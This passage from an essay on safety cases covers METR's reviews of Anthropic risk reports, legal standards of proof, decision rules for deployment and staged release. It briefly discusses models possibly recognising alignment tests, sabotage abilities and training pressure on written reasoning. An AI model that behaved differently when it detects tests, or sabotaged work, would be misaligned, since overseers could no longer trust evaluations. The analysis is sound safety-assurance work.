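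METR wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about the model, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided on the release, and a developer cannot justify a release by citing what happened afterwards.

### When METR accepted a conclusion but not the argument

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic report, which argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research and development. METR said that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the report. The staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating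 it completely.

METR still accepted the conclusion because its own later tests indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. Anthropic planned to revise the report, but METR accounted for the expected changes in its updated review and still found the support inadequate.

METR had found that the report didn't support its conclusion, not that the conclusion was false. Anthropic still needed to put the stronger evidence into the report so others could check it. Otherwise its managers might learn that a weak argument is good enough if the conclusion turns out to be right.

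### The dispute over whether research was twice as fast

The next dispute involved an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set itself. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) By that point, Anthropic planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely.

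According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast. Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up of just below 2 times, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators.

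In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had much more evidence than in its earlier reviews. Over about 11 weeks, it examined internal data and interviewed staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

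With an interval that wide, the true figure could be above or below 2, so METR's objection undercut Anthropic's statement without showing that it was false. If the threshold is meant to trigger precautions in good time, a developer that finds it plausible that it has crossed the threshold should act as though it has. The public statement also said only that the speed-up was below 2, so readers could not tell whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97.

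Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which accompanied the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied in a post, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

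Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models rather than on observations of current ones, so it did not concede that the August statement had been wrong.

### What the objections changed

Most of the changes that followed METR's objections were changes to documents.

| Objection | What followed |
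| --- | --- |
| Training may have put pressure on the model's written reasoning (2025) | Anthropic corrected its answer, revised the report and suggested steps to reduce such pressure in future models |
| Misalignment could arise at other stages of training (March 2026) | Anthropic revised the report, and METR dropped the objection |
| The report does not state which abilities sabotage would require (March 2026) | Anthropic revised the report, and METR dropped the objection |
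| Models may recognise alignment tests (2025 and March 2026) | METR kept the objection in its final version of each review |
| The evidence on automated research is inadequate (May 2026) | Anthropic planned revisions, which METR considered insufficient |
| The speed-up may already have reached a factor of 2 (November 2026) | Anthropic declared the threshold met, but gave a different reason |

The objection about training pressure came closest to changing a system, but it could affect only later models. Anthropic could answer some of the other objections by rewriting a passage. To answer the objection about recognising tests, it would have needed a research project to measure how often the model recognises them and how that affects its behaviour.

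Access made a large difference to what reviewers could find. METR learned of the training pressure and the faulty experiment only because Anthropic answered its questions. Google DeepMind's reviewers had no such access and concentrated on the case's definitions, scope and logic. They also drew up their own list of ways severe harm might occur, whereas METR, in its 2025 and March 2026 reviews, largely accepted the list in Anthropic's reports. Each approach could have found problems that the other missed.

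Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of METR's March 2026 review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the same right over their October review. It did not use the veto in either case. The October review was relatively lightweight, and its only source was Anthropic's internal report. METR expects different terms in future.

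The timing of these reviews limited what they could do. METR published its 2025 review ten weeks after officially starting work and its March 2026 review about a month after starting, and in both cases the public was already using the models. The August 2026 report concerned models that Anthropic was already using for its own research. A developer that wants objections to be able to stop a release has to invite reviewers well before the release date and give them time to finish.

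## From the state of the argument to a deployment decision

Reviewers who finish before the release date will usually leave some objections open, and somebody then has to decide whether to deploy. Courts face the same problem, because a judge must reach a verdict even when the two sides still disagree. The law makes this possible with a burden of proof, which determines who loses if nobody proves a point, and a standard of proof, which determines how strong the proof has to be.

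### Burdens and standards of proof

Gordon and Walton define these rules precisely in *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, within a formal model of argument called Carneades. They distinguish five burdens, each with a counterpart in the invented detector case.

| Burden | Meaning in law | In the invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claiming | Whoever wants a remedy must state facts that would justify it | The carmaker states its top goal |
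| Questioning | Whoever does not contest a claim concedes it | A reviewer who ignores the assumption of independent encounters concedes it |
| Production | Whoever makes a contested claim must offer some evidence | The carmaker supplies its test log |
| Persuasion | One named party loses unless its proof meets the standard at the end | The carmaker may not deploy if its proof falls short |
| Tactical | An advocate judges who would lose if the case ended now | The carmaker decides whether to pay for tests on rainy nights |

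The law assigns the burden of persuasion at the start of a trial, and only the tactical burden moves between the parties as evidence comes in.

In Carneades, an argument consists of premises, exceptions and a conclusion. An audience, such as a judge or jury, gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1. An argument counts only if the audience accepts all its premises and none of its exceptions. Whether the conclusion meets a standard of proof then depends on the heaviest arguments that count for and against it.

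Suppose the audience gives a weight of 0.7 to the carmaker's clean tests and 0.5 to the road trial, in which the detector missed three pedestrians. The last standard in the table and the thresholds α = 0.3, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.6 come from the fuller account in *A framework for relating, implementing and verifying argumentation models and their translations* (van Gijzel, 2015).

| Standard | Condition | Does the carmaker's claim meet it? |
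| --- | --- | --- |
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one argument for the claim counts | Yes |
| Preponderance of evidence | The heaviest argument for the claim outweighs the heaviest against it | Yes |
| Clear and convincing evidence | As above, and the heaviest argument for the claim exceeds α and leads by more than β | No, the lead is only 0.2 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | As above, and the heaviest argument against the claim is below γ | No |
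| Dialectical validity | An argument for the claim counts and none against it does | No |

If the carmaker proves that a slipped camera caused the three misses, the road trial no longer counts and the claim meets all five standards.

How the objection about rainy nights affects the argument depends on how the argument is worded. Gordon and Walton place the burden of production for premises on the person making the argument and for exceptions on the opponent. If "the tests represent the operating domain" is a premise, the carmaker has to support it, and until it does, the argument fails even the scintilla standard. If "the tests omit a relevant condition" is an exception, the argument counts until the reviewer establishes the exception. The wording therefore determines which side has to supply evidence, as the choice of negation did in answer set programming.

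Gordon and Walton leave the thresholds to the rules of each proceeding. They reject expressing the standards of proof as probabilities, such as 0.51 for preponderance and 0.81 for beyond reasonable doubt, and they do not add weights because arguments may not be independent. This avoids false precision, but a regulator who adopted their model, Carneades, would still have to choose three thresholds with little guidance. According to van Gijzel, Prakken and Sartor also object that Carneades mishandles shifts in the burden of persuasion.

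### The case for and against "undecided means no"

Sometimes neither side proves its case. In an example by van Gijzel, the heaviest argument that counts for a claim weighs 0.4 and the heaviest against it weighs 0.5. (Another argument against the claim weighs 0.9, but it doesn't count because nobody has supported one of its premises.) The claim fails the preponderance standard it has to meet. Its negation has to be clear and convincing, and a lead of 0.1 is too small for that. The outcome then depends entirely on who had the burden of persuasion.

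A rule that "undecided means no" puts the burden of proof on the developer. One reason for this is that the developer has the test records, can run more tests and sets the schedule. Another is that pedestrians never agreed to the risk, and a death is irreversible, while a delayed car can still be released later. The opposite rule would also give carmakers a reason to run fewer tests, because critics would then have less evidence to use against them.

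The main argument against the rule is that delay can kill people too. If human drivers kill 100 people a year on certain streets and the new cars would kill 50, every year of delay leads to 50 more deaths. Nobody can name the people who would have survived, so a cautious official is unlikely to hear from their families. The rule also favours whatever is already in use, which may never have faced a comparable test.

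The law article *Burden of proof* explains that a stricter burden produces fewer mistakes of commission, such as holding an innocent person liable, but more mistakes of omission, such as letting a liable person go. The article proposes setting the threshold where it best serves social welfare, and notes that legal scholars have paid surprisingly little attention to how strict the burden should be.

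When the safety argument for a learned component is still undecided, refusing full release seems right, mainly because the developer can ask for a more limited deployment. A carmaker that cannot yet justify selling a car may be able to justify a trial with five cars and trained drivers, which would also supply some of the missing evidence. Refusal is much harder to defend if the only choice is between full release and none.

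### The expected-loss threshold

One way to set the standard is to compare the costs of the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that the detector is acceptably safe. Deploying an unsafe detector causes a loss L, and holding back a safe one forgoes a benefit B. The expected losses are

deploying: (1 − p) × L

holding back: p × B.

Deploying has the smaller expected loss when (1 − p) × L < p × B. Adding p × L to both sides gives L < p × (L + B), so the carmaker should deploy if

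p > L ÷ (L + B).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which resembles the "more likely than not" test in civil courts. It rises to 50/51, or about 0.98, if L is 50 times B, and to about 0.999 if L is 1,000 times B.

The formula compares deploying now with never deploying, but the carmaker can usually wait and run more tests. Suppose p is 0.985, just above the threshold. The expected loss from deploying is 0.015 × 50 × B, or 0.75B. A test that settled the question for certain would remove that loss, so it would be worth running unless its expense and the benefit lost to delay came to more than 0.75B. A carmaker that only checked whether p exceeded 0.98 would skip the test and deploy too early.

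### Five decision rules applied to the detector

The expected-loss threshold is one of at least five rules for deciding whether to deploy a system, given the state of its safety argument. A regulator could instead block deployment while any objection is open or sustained, or require grounded acceptance, the cautious labelling standard in formal argumentation. It could require a fixed level of confidence, say 0.95. It could also adjust the standard to how severe and reversible the harm would be, for example by requiring confidence of 0.5 for a small trial with safety drivers and 0.95 for sale to the public.

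By the earlier sum-of-doubts calculation, confidence in the detector's safety argument is at least 0.56 while the objection about rainy nights is open, and at least 0.95 if the objection is refuted. If the objection is sustained, one of the five premises is false and the calculation gives zero. The table shows the result of each rule, with L set to 50 times B in the last row.

| Rule | Objection open | Objection sustained | Objection refuted |
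| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block on any unresolved objection | Hold | Hold | Deploy |
| Grounded acceptance | Hold | Hold | Deploy |
| Confidence of at least 0.95 | Hold | Hold | Deploy |
| Standard scaled to severity and reversibility | Small trial only | Hold | Deploy |
| Smallest expected loss | Hold | Hold | Hold |

A rule that blocks deployment while any objection is unresolved would have stopped the Nimrod, whose fatal hazard was marked "open". But the rule ignores how much risk each objection raises, so a doubt about hail would block deployment just as a doubt about brakes would.

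Grounded acceptance is a little more selective about which objections count. An objection to the colour of the car's seats has no effect, because it attacks nothing in the safety argument. But an unsettled dispute about whether the floodlights were on at the supplier's track leaves the whole argument undecided, however small the risk.

A fixed confidence threshold can distinguish trivial doubts from serious ones, but it is only as accurate as the assessor's guesses. It also requires the same confidence for a slow delivery robot as for a lorry.

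Scaling the standard accounts for the difference between the robot and the lorry. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* likewise holds that the required confidence should rise with the potential harm. It notes that standards for aircraft software and car electronics specify how much assurance each level of risk requires, but developers of frontier AI have no such standard and must decide for themselves. A developer could abuse a scaled standard by calling a large release a "trial", or by expanding it in steps that each look too small to need much evidence.

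When the objection is sustained, the zero for a small trial is a verdict on the carmaker's argument and does not mean that the detector is certainly unsafe. Still, the verdict looks perverse, because supervised driving on rainy nights is how the carmaker would fill the gap in its tests. The carmaker should therefore write a separate argument for the trial, showing that trained drivers will brake when the detector misses someone.

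Only the expected-loss rule still holds back the detector after the carmaker has refuted the objection, because 0.95 is below the 0.98 threshold. Using the sum of doubts, the assessor would need about 99.6% confidence in each of the five premises to reach 0.98. To apply the rule, people have to state how bad they think each mistake would be, but p, L and B are all estimates, and a small change in p can reverse the decision. The rule also uses a single figure for L, although a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 5,000 would do far less harm than one that misses 1 in 100.

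These faults suggest using the rules together. The carmaker should first refute every significant objection or have someone accept it as a residual doubt. The severity and reversibility of the harm should then determine how strong the remaining evidence must be. The expected-loss formula is most useful for choosing that standard in advance and is less reliable for deciding a close case.

### Preventing cheap objections from blocking everything

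Under the first two rules, one person could delay a release for months by filing hundreds of objections, perhaps written by a language model. But a carmaker that ignored all of them might miss an important one.

Courts reduce this problem by separating the burden of production from the burden of persuasion. Gordon and Walton explain that in a California murder trial, the prosecution must prove that the defendant killed with malice. If the defendant pleads self-defence, the prosecution must disprove that as well. In a civil case, by contrast, defendants must prove the exceptions they plead.

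A safety review could follow the model of a criminal trial, with the carmaker in the prosecution's position. A reviewer would have to produce some support for an objection, and the carmaker would then have to refute it. According to *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, the standard for production is much lower than the standard for persuasion. Some authorities require only a "scintilla" of evidence, and others require enough that reasonable people could disagree.

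The objection about rainy nights would easily pass screening, because the reviewer can point to the test schedule and to the glare from wet roads. An objection such as "something unforeseen may happen" would fail. If screening takes ten minutes per objection, one person can screen 400 in about 67 hours, and the carmaker has to investigate only those that pass. The screener should be independent of the carmaker.

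### Hawkins's five responses to a challenge

An objection that passes the screening needs a response. Hawkins gives five ways to respond and illustrates them with the safety case for an insulin pump. The last column shows how they apply to the invented detector.

| Response | Insulin pump | Detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebut the challenge | Users might modify the pump, but tests before release show that it is tamper-proof | Show that some valid tests did cover rain at night |
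| Change the system or the argument | Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, so the team adds this hazard and a claim about controlling it | Retrain the detector, or exclude rainy nights from the operating domain |
| Add a confidence argument | The design document might not match the manufactured pump, so the team cites the engineers' qualifications, reviews and document control | Show that the supplier ran its night-time trial properly |
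| Add an operational argument | Users might not follow the guide, so the operator trains them and audits how they use the pump | Show that drivers take over when rain begins after dark |
| Monitor | The list of hazards might be incomplete, so users get a way to report new ones | Record late detections on rainy nights |

One challenge can need more than one response. The team answers the doubt about the list of hazards by monitoring and by arguing that qualified people compiled it through a rigorous process. Hawkins describes adding the allergic reaction to the hazard log as rebutting the counter-evidence, but "change" is a better description because the counter-evidence was correct. A decision-maker can leave the system as it is after a rebuttal, but adding a hazard to the log protects nobody until engineers have controlled the hazard.

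The responses also differ in what evidence exists at the time of release. Test results can support a rebuttal immediately. The pump's training records and audit reports will exist only once patients are using it, so a decision based on an operational argument relies partly on a promise that the training and audits will take place. Monitoring leaves the challenge unanswered but lets the operator find out later whether it was right. This is reasonable if warning signs come before serious harm, but a poor response if the first sign would be a pedestrian's death.

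Hawkins recommends keeping a record of defeated challenges, even after removing them from the main diagram. Otherwise a later engineer might cancel tamper-proofing to save money without knowing which challenge it addressed.

### Conditional and staged release

A developer can limit the damage from a mistaken safety claim by starting small. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show why this matters even when confidence is high. Suppose assessors are 99% confident that an aircraft's chance of an accident is at most 1 in a billion per flight, and are sure that it is no worse than 1 in 1,000. The bound on the risk of the next flight is

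0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

Almost all of this comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Proving an even lower accident rate with the same confidence would hardly change the result. Safe operation improves the result slowly. With 80% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000, it takes 1,000 missions without an accident to justify a bound of 1 in 10,000.

Strigini (2025) suggests adding backup claims. If engineers are 90% confident in a rate of 1 in 10 million, and the rate could otherwise be as high as 1 in 100, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. If they can also show that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 even when the main claim is wrong, the bound falls to about 1 in 100,000. If they are only 90% confident in the backup claim, the bound is about 1 in 9,000. The carmaker could base a backup claim on a separate radar that brakes for obstacles.

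Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn cautious release into a calculation. Their basic version starts with a probability P that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. The system then completes some amount of operation without one, and the question is how much further operation this justifies. Let k be the future operation as a multiple of the past, and let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got this far without a mishap. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of no mishap in the future period is

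[P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)] ÷ [P + (1 − P) × x].

Nobody knows x, so the method uses whichever value gives the lowest result. A very dangerous system would probably have failed already, and a nearly perfect one will probably not fail soon, so the worst case lies in between. For P = 0.82 and k = 1, the worst case is x ≈ 0.475, where the formula gives 0.95. Someone who was 82% sure at the start can therefore be 95% sure that the system will run for the same amount of operation again without failing.

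| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Initial confidence needed for 95% confidence of no mishap |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.95 |

Modest initial confidence can thus justify a modest next step. A very large step needs almost as much confidence at the start as at the end, so a short pilot does little to justify a very large release.

The multiple applies to the fleet's total operation, so a growing fleet reaches the limit sooner. In an example by Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, or 120 vehicle-months. With k = 5, this supports another 600 vehicle-months, which is ten years for a fleet of five. If the manufacturer then adds ten vehicles a month, the period shrinks to about ten months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period stays above 15 months. A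 regulator could therefore control the risk by limiting how fast the fleet grows.

The method requires that the vehicles and their surroundings stay the same, so driving in summer is little evidence about winter. A single mishap removes all the confidence gained. Bishop and colleagues consider the method suitable for the whole life of simple vehicles in controlled places, such as mines, but only for the early operation of cars on public roads. For cars, they replace "no fault" with "a failure rate too low to matter over the period in question", because few people would believe that a complex learned system has no dangerous fault.

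The carmaker could not apply the method directly to missed pedestrians. A detector exactly at its limit of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters has a 5% chance of a miss within about 513 encounters, so without evidence of a lower rate, the carmaker could never be 95% confident of no misses beyond that number. Applying the method to collisions would make more sense because they should be much rarer. Software updates are another difficulty, but *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later methods that allow for them.

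A staged deployment also resolves an objection only if the early stages include the disputed condition. A pilot run in a dry summer would give the carmaker more of the evidence it already has. The carmaker should either keep rainy nights outside the operating domain or include them with a safety driver, and decide in advance what result would allow the next stage.

AI developers have similar options. Ziosi and colleagues mention gradual release, restricted access, and hosting a model so that users reach it through the developer's own service. A developer can switch off a hosted model but cannot recall one that people have downloaded, so releasing a model for download should have to meet a higher standard.

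### Who may accept a residual risk

Some risk will remain, and somebody has to accept it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* expects company executives to make that decision. They may have little technical background, so the paper recommends presenting confidence visually where possible. A diagram can help executives see where the doubts are, but it does not make them the right people to accept the risk.

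Executives may weigh the losses differently from the public. Suppose the loss to society from a mistaken release would be 50 times the benefit, but the carmaker would pay only a tenth of that loss in compensation and lost sales. For the carmaker, L is 5 times B and the threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83. With honest figures and correct arithmetic, it would deploy at a confidence of 0.95, although the threshold for society as a whole is 0.98.

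For this reason, someone outside the company should set the limit on serious risks to the public. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents rather than leaving it to manufacturers, as Ziosi and colleagues note. Frontier AI companies mostly choose their own thresholds. Some treat crossing a threshold as a reason not to release a model, while others treat it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, which makes their decisions hard to compare.

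Many industries divide risks into three bands: those that are intolerable, those low enough to accept, and those in between, which the developer must reduce as far as is reasonably practicable. A project manager might reasonably accept a risk in the lowest band. For a risk in the middle band, someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should check whether further reduction is practicable. No manager should be able to sign off on an intolerable risk.

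Ziosi and colleagues also describe a principle under which a developer may accept one risk in return for an equal or greater reduction in risk elsewhere. A car that is more dangerous to pedestrians on rainy nights but much safer for passengers could satisfy this principle. Whether it should be accepted also depends on fairness, because pedestrians would bear more risk for the passengers' benefit.

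Whoever accepts a risk should read the evidence, give reasons and set a date to review the risk, because the Nimrod case showed that a signature alone offers little protection.

### Reopening the decision

Using the system may produce evidence that the decision to deploy it was wrong. Under UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, developers update the safety case with feedback from actual use. The standard relies on safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits, each linked to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its limit, the developer has evidence against that claim.

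Some indicators count harm, such as injuries. Others, such as near misses, may give a warning before anyone is hurt. Bishop and colleagues say the main difficulty with these early signs is working out how they relate to actual accidents.

Suppose the carmaker releases its car and sets a limit of four misses in the first 1,000 encounters on rainy nights. If the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100 there, which is bad enough to break the overall limit, it has about a 97% chance of exceeding four. If it misses 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 0.4%, and exceeding four would be a false alarm. The indicator separates the two cases well, but only after the detector has missed five people. The carmaker should therefore also count late detections, which are more frequent and usually harmless.

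*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes an aircraft that taxis by itself. A safety mechanism has to disengage the learned perception component when the aircraft strays too far from its path. In its numerical example, the mechanism's performance is validated if it fails to disengage the component at most twice in ten taxi operations. This test is weak, because a mechanism that fails 30% of the time would pass it about 38% of the time.

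The same paper also covers the case where operators relax a limit, for instance by letting the aircraft stray further before the mechanism acts. The indicator should still count violations of the original limit. Otherwise, the record will look better while the risk rises. In the example, the updated risk can exceed its target before anyone observes harm.

Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, connects such measurements to the argument. Assessors record their belief in each claim in words, such as "very high", and software can revise the overall belief when an indicator changes. They set the criteria for deployment before they list and assess the challenges, and also set criteria for continued operation after release. Setting the deployment criteria first makes it harder to adjust them to fit the result.

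When counter-evidence appears, Hawkins advises finding the claims it affects directly, then tracing the effect on everything that depends on them. Meanwhile, the operator may have to restrict the system or stop using it. If the operator decides the argument is still strong enough, it should write down why and have someone review the reasoning. Five misses on rainy nights should lead the carmaker to ban self-driving in those conditions immediately, while letting the cars continue on dry days. Stopping every car would be appropriate if the engineers suspected a fault that affected dry days too.

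### What developers must justify before release

Legal duties vary greatly between industries. The new United Nations rules for automated driving set the goal of no unreasonable risk, but somebody still has to judge whether the manufacturer's safety case answers an objection well enough.

Bishop and colleagues explain that civil aviation rules translate into a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures, but manufacturers do not have to demonstrate this statistically for design faults. Testing cannot confirm a rate that low, so Western regulators accept compliance with guidelines on good development practice. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good development together with independent checks, including statistical testing. The systems it assesses this way usually have less extreme targets, because each is only one of several layers of protection.

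Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice (2025) for general-purpose AI commit to explaining in a model report why they are proceeding with deployment. Signing is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers must also set criteria for acceptable risk that include a safety margin. The margin should allow for several objections that reviewers raise: that testers did not draw out the model's full ability, that the model may become more capable after the assessment, and that users may get around its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer should reduce it, halt deployment or withdraw the model.

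Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that companies' own safety frameworks often lacked such margins. They also question whether safety cases suit frontier AI at all, since a case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. Public information about how companies decide to use new models internally is particularly scarce. The most advanced systems are often used there first, and some jurisdictions may not regulate that use.
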